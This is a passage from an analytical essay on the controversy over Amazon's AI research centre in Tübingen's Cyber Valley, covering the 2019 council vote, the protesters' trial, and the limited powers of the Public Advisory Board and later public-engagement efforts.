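Opponents also feared that well-paid newcomers would drive up rents. Palmer asked why 100 extra jobs should be a problem when the town had created almost 10,000 in the past decade. The figures he had given a year earlier in *Neujahrsrede von Oberbürgermeister Boris Palmer* (Palmer, 2019) broadly support the comparison. Since 2006 Tübingen had gained about 10,000 jobs (25 per cent) and 8,000 residents (ten per cent). That implies a population of roughly 88,000, so 100 jobs would mean about one new Amazon employee for every 880 residents. Even the 200 employees in later plans would have been few in comparison.

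However, the 2019 speech also gives some support to the other side. Palmer said that growth was beginning to overstretch the town and called for a "growth brake". He reported that the fiercest criticism of growth concerned the technology park, and he opposed expanding the park beyond its existing limits. But he expected the city to have allocated all the remaining plots there by 2020. The jobs would arrive years before many of the flats, because he wanted to build nothing before the end of the 2020s on the Saiben, the largest area set aside for new housing. People had often urged the city to develop it faster because of the housing shortage.

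At its last meeting of 2018, when Amazon's option was also on the agenda, the council voted unanimously to protect tenants by limiting rents on 90 per cent of new flats on city land. Palmer believed that no other German city had such a rule. He expected about a quarter of all new flats to be social housing and almost half to have a rent limit. The rule would help people who moved into those flats, but not tenants in existing buildings, where most people lived.

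Palmer's figures cover jobs and residents, not rents, so they cannot show how much the centre would raise rents. The effect of 100 or 200 employees was probably too small to notice. The objection makes more sense when applied to the whole hill. Amazon and Bosch together planned up to 900 jobs, nearly a tenth of the jobs the town had gained since 2006, and each project looks harmless beside the total. In August 2026 Südwest Presse's *Cyber Valley Start-up Campus* reported that a large building plot on the Obere Viehweide would have space for more than 1,000 new jobs instead of 700. This may be the plot for Bosch's campus, for which the figure was also 700.

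### The case for approval

Palmer's main argument was that a refusal would achieve nothing. He said in January 2020 that finance ministers decide what taxes Amazon pays, that wages in its warehouses depend on the minimum wage, the unions and the customers, and that anyone in Tübingen could protect the local shops by buying from them. In his view, a refusal would only damage Cyber Valley, in which the state, the university and the Max Planck Society had placed high hopes. He cited the sociologist Max Weber, who held that politicians must answer for the consequences of their actions. Palmer therefore thought councillors should consider what their vote would lead to, rather than whether it expressed their own values.

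This is a good reply to the complaints about shops, taxes and warehouses. Amazon also had research centres in Berlin, Dresden and Aachen, and could have moved the work to one of them. But the alliance's fears about company influence and surveillance concerned the centre itself. Refusing the land would have made a difference to those concerns, at least locally, so an argument from consequences does not settle the matter for Amazon. Palmer addressed the dangers of AI in one sentence, asking whether it was not better to do the research oneself and understand it than to leave it to the Chinese.

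He also pointed out that Bosch's centre, with seven times as many planned jobs as Amazon's, had met with little criticism, and concluded that the dispute was about the American company. He was probably right about the general public, but less so about the alliance, which had opposed Cyber Valley as a whole from the start.

Engler, the rector, made much the same case in the University of Tübingen's statement. He warned the council against bringing in "extraneous" considerations, since nobody in Tübingen would decide the dispute over Amazon's wages or the taxation of multinational companies. He said a refusal would send a "devastating signal" to AI researchers far beyond Germany. He reminded the council that the federal government and the Humboldt Foundation were about to bring up to 30 leading AI researchers to Germany, and that the university was working hard to attract a good share of them.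 He said Tübingen was growing but was still some way behind the best places in the world.

It is unclear how long councillors had to consider this. The statement is dated 9 October 2019, but the file name on the university's website contains the date 12 November. According to the statement, Engler spoke "on Tuesday". This fits 12 November, a Tuesday two days before the vote, slightly better than 9 October, a Wednesday, although the university could have published his remarks the day after he made them.

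Engler did not name any researcher who would stay away, and he said himself that the consequences of a refusal were impossible to foresee. A public rejection could plausibly have done some damage, because it would have made news. But a scientist offered a well-funded professorship has more to consider than a council vote about a neighbouring plot, and the university and the Max Planck institute would have stayed where they were.

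Both men also believed that the region's prosperity depended on AI. Engler said that industry in Baden-Württemberg, from medium-sized textile and metal firms to large corporations, could not do without it. In his 2019 speech, Palmer warned that if others developed the self-driving car, the state could become the Ruhr of the 21st century, a reference to the declining coal and steel region. For the consortium's tenth anniversary, Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Cyber Valley feiert Jubiläum* (2026) said that the research was excellent but that there were few products.

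### The Greens and the Left

Councillors were torn between distrust of Amazon and the prospect of new jobs, according to Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik. The Greens also had ethical doubts. Their group and others had called for the Public Advisory Board, but the board would have no insight into the companies' own research, so even councillors who trusted it to oversee Cyber Valley could not expect it to oversee Amazon's building.

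The Greens also had political reasons to hesitate. Palmer was then a member of the party, as was Winfried Kretschmann, the state premier, whose government was paying for much of Cyber Valley. Greens who voted no were voting against both men, while those who voted yes had to defend a company whose treatment of workers and small shops even Palmer would not defend.

The Left's four councillors very probably opposed the sale, although Palmer's figures do not confirm it. The party gave a speech at the rally on 10 October, and its proposal that month to apply the civil clause to Bosch's plot suggests that it cared about how the research would be used as well as about Amazon.

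### The disrupted meeting and the trial

The alliance had called for civil disobedience at the meeting on 14 November. The activists' own account, from DFG-VK, describes a stall outside the town hall with leaflets and hot drinks, and visitors inside with protest T-shirts and placards. One group sang a song written for the occasion. Another stood with a banner between the councillors and the meeting's chair, Palmer, and shouted slogans until the police pushed them out of the room. One man began to read from the German army's paper on artificial intelligence, which the alliance quoted on dual use, but the police led him away before he had finished.

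DFG-VK calls the police "brutal". Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik say only that the activists had to leave because the meeting could not continue in an orderly way. Palmer said the city had never before needed police to secure a vote in the town hall. The activists could hardly have expected to stay after standing between the chair and the council. The man with the army paper at least had something relevant to say, but visitors to a council meeting have no right to speak whenever they wish.

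From October 2020, three activists received penal orders for trespass, which are convictions that a German court issues in writing without a hearing and that become final unless the accused objects. All three objected. The first trial opened on 25 November 2020, as about 100 supporters rallied outside the court. Palmer and a senior police officer gave evidence. The defence questioned whether the mayor could file a trespass complaint without asking the council, and the court did not settle the question that day. However, the defence's argument was unlikely to succeed because the state's municipal code lets the chair of a council meeting keep order and decide who may remain in the room.

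On 1 December the court convicted the defendant after only a few minutes and imposed a fine of 50 daily rates of 30 euros, or 1,500 euros. German courts set the number of daily rates by the seriousness of the offence and the amount of each by the offender's income. The other two activists then withdrew their objections and paid, to avoid further legal costs. In March 2021 the alliance held another rally in front of the town hall to draw attention back to its criticism of Cyber Valley.

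### The centre after the vote

Amazon announced on 28 November 2019 that a research group called the "Lablet" would start work in Tübingen in December, before the building was ready. The group, with Schölkopf as its scientific adviser, would study topics including how AI systems can identify causes and explain their decisions. It would later become part of the larger research centre.

According to Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik, the centre opened in February 2023, about two years later than planned. Some staff may have moved in earlier, since Michael Black referred in 2022 to Amazon's "new research facility next to the Max Planck Campus".

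Black was welcoming the Science Hub, a further partnership that Amazon and the Max Planck Society founded in Tübingen in 2022. It was Amazon's first of this kind outside the United States, where it had similar partnerships with universities including MIT and Columbia. Amazon provided nearly 700,000 euros for the first of five planned years. The agreement initially covered four Max Planck institutes. It also set rules for intellectual property and allowed Max Planck scientists to work part-time at Amazon, as Black and Schölkopf had already done.

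Its first projects were a mixture of basic research and retail. Six doctoral fellowships funded research on causality, including a project with Amazon Web Services on what can be learned by combining different sets of data. In another project, Amazon Fashion and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken wanted to create a 3D image of a customer's body under the clothes, so that customers would order the right size and return fewer parcels. None of these projects was military. But the opponents had said that Amazon would use its ties to public institutes to improve its own business, and the Max Planck Society openly presented the Amazon Fashion project as an example of the benefits.

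It is unclear whether Amazon created the 100 jobs it had promised, or the 200 in the later plans. The building has opened, but neither the Max Planck Society's announcement nor Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik's article gives staff numbers. Amazon is still expanding in Germany. Stanciuc (2026), in *Amazon plans to make a €16bn investment in Germany in 2027*, reports plans for a new AI laboratory in Berlin.

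## What did the Public Advisory Board and the other commitments change?

Before the council approved the sale in November 2019, Cyber Valley had set up the Public Advisory Board to examine the ethical and social implications of its research. The board could question a project but not stop it, and it saw only a small part of the research on the hill. No source names a proposal that anyone changed or withdrew on its advice. Amazon, the university and the consortium also promised more openness and debate, but these promises were even less binding.

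In 2026, Cyber Valley and Ammicht Quinn described the board as a result of the protests. Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik credit the Greens' council group, among others, with initiating it. Both accounts are plausible, since councillors would be unlikely to have asked for such a board if nobody had complained. The occupiers demanded to share in decisions and to see research projects and contracts, but their list did not include an advisory board. The board was closer to the alliance's July 2018 request that somebody assess the consequences of new technology before it received public support, although the board assessed projects that companies paid for.

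### How the board worked

Cyber Valley (2019) announced the Public Advisory Board on 27 August, about eleven weeks before the council vote. Its members could read every application that research groups in the consortium made to the Research Fund. They then took part in the meetings of the Research Fund Board, a separate committee of representatives from politics, science and industry, where they could ask for more information, make recommendations, express concerns and argue with the others. The fund board, on which academics had the majority, made the decision based on scientific excellence.

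An ethical objection therefore had no fixed weight, and the fund board could consider it and still approve the project because the science was good. Cyber Valley did not announce any duty to answer objections in writing or to publish them. Still, the Public Advisory Board's members saw proposals before approval, which is the best time to ask difficult questions, and the companies' representatives had to listen.

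The fund was to hand out 5 million euros over four years. The industrial partners supplied the money but did not set the topics. Cyber Valley's call for proposals, *CyVyRF2021* (2021), invited scientists from the two universities and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, preferably early in their careers, to propose basic research of their own choosing. Earlier projects had received 250,000 euros on average and run for about three years. The call also listed research themes that came mainly from the industry partners, such as energy-efficient AI, robotics, "Ethical Algorithms" and "Crazy new ideas". Applicants could ignore the list, but those who knew that companies sat on the fund board might have had reason to consider it.

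### The members

The state science minister, Theresia Bauer, appointed the members. Of the first nine, five were professors or heads of research institutions: Ammicht Quinn; Heinrich Bülthoff, a retired director of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics; Armin Grunwald, who headed the German parliament's office for technology assessment; Ulrich Hemel of the Weltethos-Institut, an ethics institute in Tübingen; and Sandra Richter, director of the German Literature Archive. Lorena Jaume-Palasí had helped write the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI. Katharina Schmidt had founded a start-up that used AI to investigate why bees die, and Nicola Wettmarshausen was a science journalist.

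The ninth was Lukas Weber, a student who helped to organise the Fridays for Future climate protests in Heidelberg. Bauer said it was important to include the younger generation, whose everyday lives AI would change most. A tenth seat was for a member of Tübingen's city council, to recognise the council's "constructive and critical" part in the local debate. This meant that one person accountable to the town's voters could see all the applications.

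The board had a wider range of experience than an ordinary grant committee, but it was less independent than Cyber Valley's description suggests. The minister who chose its members belonged to the government that funded much of the consortium. Ammicht Quinn worked for one of the consortium's founding partners, and Bülthoff had worked for another. They could still be critical, and anyone who knows enough about AI in Tübingen to judge it is likely to have a similar connection. But the board included nobody from the alliance or IMI, and its one student came from a different university from the students who had occupied the Kupferbau.

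### What the board could not do or see

The board published a mission statement in December 2020. According to the version on its website, the board has no power to stop or obstruct research and usually does not want to (Cyber Valley). Responsibility lies with the individual researchers, and the board wants to encourage them to think about the consequences of their work.

In Cyber Valley's April 2021 interview *I see myself as a moderator who organizes dialog*, its public engagement manager, Patrick Klügel, said that the constitutional freedom of research made dual use hard to control. That freedom is a good argument against letting a committee forbid research, particularly one whose members a minister appoints. It is a weaker argument against a veto over grants from the fund, because no scientist has a right to a grant and a refusal would not have stopped anybody from doing the work with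 other money. Cyber Valley could also have left the decision to the fund board and published the advisory board's objections, which would have restricted nobody's research.

The fund was also small, at five million euros over four years, or 1.25 million a year. The state's 165 million between late 2016 and late 2022 comes to about 27 million a year, some 22 times as much. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and the fund contained company money, but it gives an idea of how much research in Cyber Valley went ahead without passing the board. The fund also spent its money more slowly than planned. According to its page on the Cyber Valley website, the first projects began in 2020 and the last end in 2026.

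The board also could not examine what the companies did in their own laboratories, so Amazon could have a representative in the consortium and a building next to the Max Planck institute without showing the board anything. The board's remit also excluded other company money for public research, such as Amazon's first-year payment for its Science Hub with the Max Planck Society, which was more than half of what the Research Fund was meant to spend annually.

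Fabian Sinz, the scientist with IARPA funding, also received a grant from the Research Fund for a project on why computer vision often fails with distorted or unfamiliar pictures that people can interpret. The board could read that application, but it had no say over the IARPA money, which worried the critics far more and which only the university had examined.

### What the board did

The board first met in September 2019, according to Cyber Valley's *Public Advisory Board*. At its second meeting, on 13 November, the day before the council vote, it elected Ammicht Quinn as spokesperson. It also recommended that scientists consider possible applications and their effects on society early in their research. Cyber Valley (2019) reported that the board would now work out how to help them do this, perhaps using the European Union's ethics guidelines and the United Nations' Sustainable Development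 Goals.

This advice was sensible but required little of anyone. As one practical result, the Weltethos-Institut began to develop a course in ethical reasoning for researchers with Ammicht Quinn's centre at the university. The course included an introductory video in which Hemel explains how to reach an ethical decision. It is unclear how many researchers took it.

Hemel became deputy spokesperson at the third meeting, on 5 March 2020, and said that the researchers' ethical sensitivity had already "developed enormously" (Cyber Valley (2020)). The board was then six months old, and Hemel gave no example. Ammicht Quinn was more cautious in Cyber Valley's *Border protection must not take precedence over human rights* (August 2022), an interview about AI in migration. The board had asked young researchers where their work might end up in the best and the worst of all possible worlds, and what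 they could do now to influence that. According to Ammicht Quinn, some were very aware of the problem, while others replied that they did research and that this had nothing to do with it.

Ammicht Quinn gave a good reason for asking these questions early. A scientist can still change a great deal at the beginning of a project but cannot foresee the product, and by the time the product is visible, it is often too late to change it. The opponents had made almost the same argument about weapons.

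The interview is the closest thing to a statement by the board on migration, though Ammicht Quinn spoke only for herself. She criticised a lie detector from the EU research project iBorderCtrl. Asylum seekers talk to an animated border guard on a screen while software analyses them for signs of lying. In her account, the system mistakes the reactions of traumatised people for deception. She said that no machine should make decisions about people's lives, even in part, but she supported technology for rescuing people at sea. She also criticised the city of Tübingen for keeping a list of asylum seekers it considered potentially dangerous, which the state's data protection commissioner had banned. Border surveillance was among the fears protesters had listed in the call for the first rally in 2018. Four years later, the consortium published similar criticism on its own website, but of systems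 that others had built.

It is much harder to tell what the board did with the proposals, its main task. The fund supported 20 projects, and Cyber Valley says that the board reviewed the ethical and societal implications of each. Most look harmless, such as those on weather forecasting, teaching musical instruments, building with bamboo, and artificial organs on which surgeons can practise. Two projects in Aamir Ahmad's group at the University of Stuttgart are closer to what the opponents feared. One developed flying robots that detect and track wild animals and interpret their behaviour, and the other taught small aircraft to find rising warm air so that they can stay up longer (Cyber Valley, 2025). The first is meant for conservation, but an army would also want drones that follow moving targets and stay in the air longer, so it would be useful to know what the board asked about these two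 projects.

Cyber Valley has not published the board's comments on these or any other projects. Nor has it said how many applications the fund turned down, or whether ethical concerns played a part. The board may have improved some proposals, since a researcher who expects a question about misuse may rewrite an application before submitting it. Such influence would leave no trace, but the consortium cannot claim credit for it without evidence. Cyber Valley had introduced the board as "an additional element of transparency", but it provided that transparency to only about ten people.

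The protesters do not seem to have been impressed. In its 2021 account, DFG-VK complains that the contracts were still secret and does not mention the board. The Reutlinger General-Anzeiger's report on the alliance's rally in March 2021, a year and a half after the board began work, was also about a lack of transparency. Silence about the board does not prove that the protesters were dissatisfied with it, but if they had thought it met their demands, they would probably have said so.

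### The board in 2026

By 2026 the board had lost its main task, reviewing proposals, probably because the Research Fund had given out its money. Ammicht Quinn said in March that the board's "initial responsibilities" had included reviewing proposals and making recommendations. She said it had never seen itself as a "moral control body" but had pointed out that digital research needed more disciplines. The board's current page no longer mentions proposals. The board's role is now to advise Cyber Valley GmbH, the consortium's management company, raise critical issues and take part in discussions.

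The page lists six members. Ammicht Quinn, Jaume-Palasí, Schmidt and Wettmarshausen remain from the original nine. The other two are Karin Widmayer, who represents the city council, and Klügel, who used to run the consortium's public engagement. Weber has left, and no student has replaced him. The page includes warnings that AI can concentrate power in a few hands, make people dependent on individual companies and create new military applications. The board now shares several of the protesters' concerns but no longer has the one procedure that let it raise them about a particular project.

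### Amazon's open laboratory

Two weeks after the council vote, Amazon promised that the Lablet, its new research group in Tübingen, would be unusually open. Scientists would choose their own topics out of curiosity instead of making small improvements to products. The company also wanted to talk regularly with politicians and civil society, for example at public events. The team would "strive to share" its work as publications, open-source code and data.

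Amazon had promised only to strive to publish, so it could still decide what to publish, and it named no outside body that could check. It did have a reason to keep the promise, because good academics rarely want to work where they cannot publish. But the promise covered only one group in the centre, the Lablet, so opponents could not use it to find out about the research they distrusted most. Amazon's *Tübingen*, a page for scientists interested in working there, links research at the site to several parts of the company's business, including Amazon Web Services, robotics and a delivery system called Scout. The Lablet was also close to the cloud business, since its head, Yasser Jadidi, was a senior manager at the Amazon Web Services AI laboratory in Tübingen (Amazon).

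### Public engagement and the exhibition

In March 2021 the consortium started a public engagement programme (Cyber Valley). Anyone could question researchers at a monthly office hour, starting with the professors Jakob Macke and Maria Wirzberger. Residents could also invite a scientist to tea, at first only by video because of the pandemic, and the scientist would interview them. The programme also included a podcast and a residency of three to six months for a science journalist. Christina Elmer of *Der Spiegel* was the first resident journalist.

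The programme dealt with a failing that Hennig had admitted, which was that researchers had never tried to explain their work to the town. Some of them now did so every month. Klügel insisted that this was a conversation and not public relations, but a resident who objected to a project at the office hour could only hope that the scientist would consider the objection.

The consortium and the Berlin School of Public Engagement and Open Science also helped to write a code for public engagement that came out in 2022. According to Cyber Valley's *Principles for a better dialogue between science and society*, it was Germany's first such code and sets out principles and quality standards for two-way dialogue. It covers how institutions should talk to the public, but not which research they do or whose money they take.

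The exhibition *Cyber and the City* opened in Tübingen's city museum in February 2023, the same month as Amazon's centre. Twelve students of cultural studies and 20 master's students of machine learning had worked on it with the museum for three semesters. In one installation, visitors could try out software that manipulates faces in videos and learn how to spot the results (Thies 2023, in *Cyber and the City*). The exhibition was due to close in October but ran until January 2024, and it won the German Research Foundation's Communicator Award. Thiemeyer, who curated it, says he and his colleagues took up the subject because of the protests. The exhibition could not bind anyone to commitments, but it probably explained the dispute to more people than the board did.

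### The citizens' council

The most ambitious attempt to involve the public was a citizens' council called "AI and Freedom". According to the University of Tübingen's *Bürgerrat empfiehlt bürgernahe KI-Forschung* (2025), organisers drew 40 people of mixed ages and levels of education by lot from four places in Baden-Württemberg, none of them Tübingen. The members met four times in late 2024, questioned experts and voted on nine recommendations, which they gave to the new science minister, Petra Olschowski, on 10 March 2025.

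One recommendation came close to the occupiers' wish to share in decisions. Citizens could propose research topics, experts would check any proposal with enough support, and the state would fund the research. The council also wanted society's priorities to influence the choice of topics and called for permanent citizens' councils on AI in transport. But three of the nine recommendations aimed to get people to donate more data to researchers, with elected bodies supervising how researchers used some of it. None of the nine dealt with military research or contracts with companies. A random group from the whole state had no particular reason to take up a dispute in Tübingen, so the omission is not evidence that the protesters' concerns were unfounded.

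A research centre at the university started the citizens' council, and the university and the Volkswagen Foundation paid for it, although Cyber Valley, in its retrospective, counts both the council and the exhibition among the initiatives it launched. Klügel, who helped to run the council, said the organisers had promised its members a committee "which makes a difference" (University of Tübingen). However, the ministry, Cyber Valley and everyone else the council addressed were free to ignore its recommendations.

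Schild interviewed three of the members for *Finally having a say on AI*. Robin Schleser, a programmer, said the minister felt that the council had confirmed what the government was already doing, but there was "no concrete plan" to start anything new. Rainer Hellberg, a retired exporter, was a little disappointed that months of work by 40 people had ended in a 20-minute presentation. Olschowski informed the cabinet the next day, and on 2 July the advisory board discussed the recommendations with members and other residents at a public event in Stuttgart.
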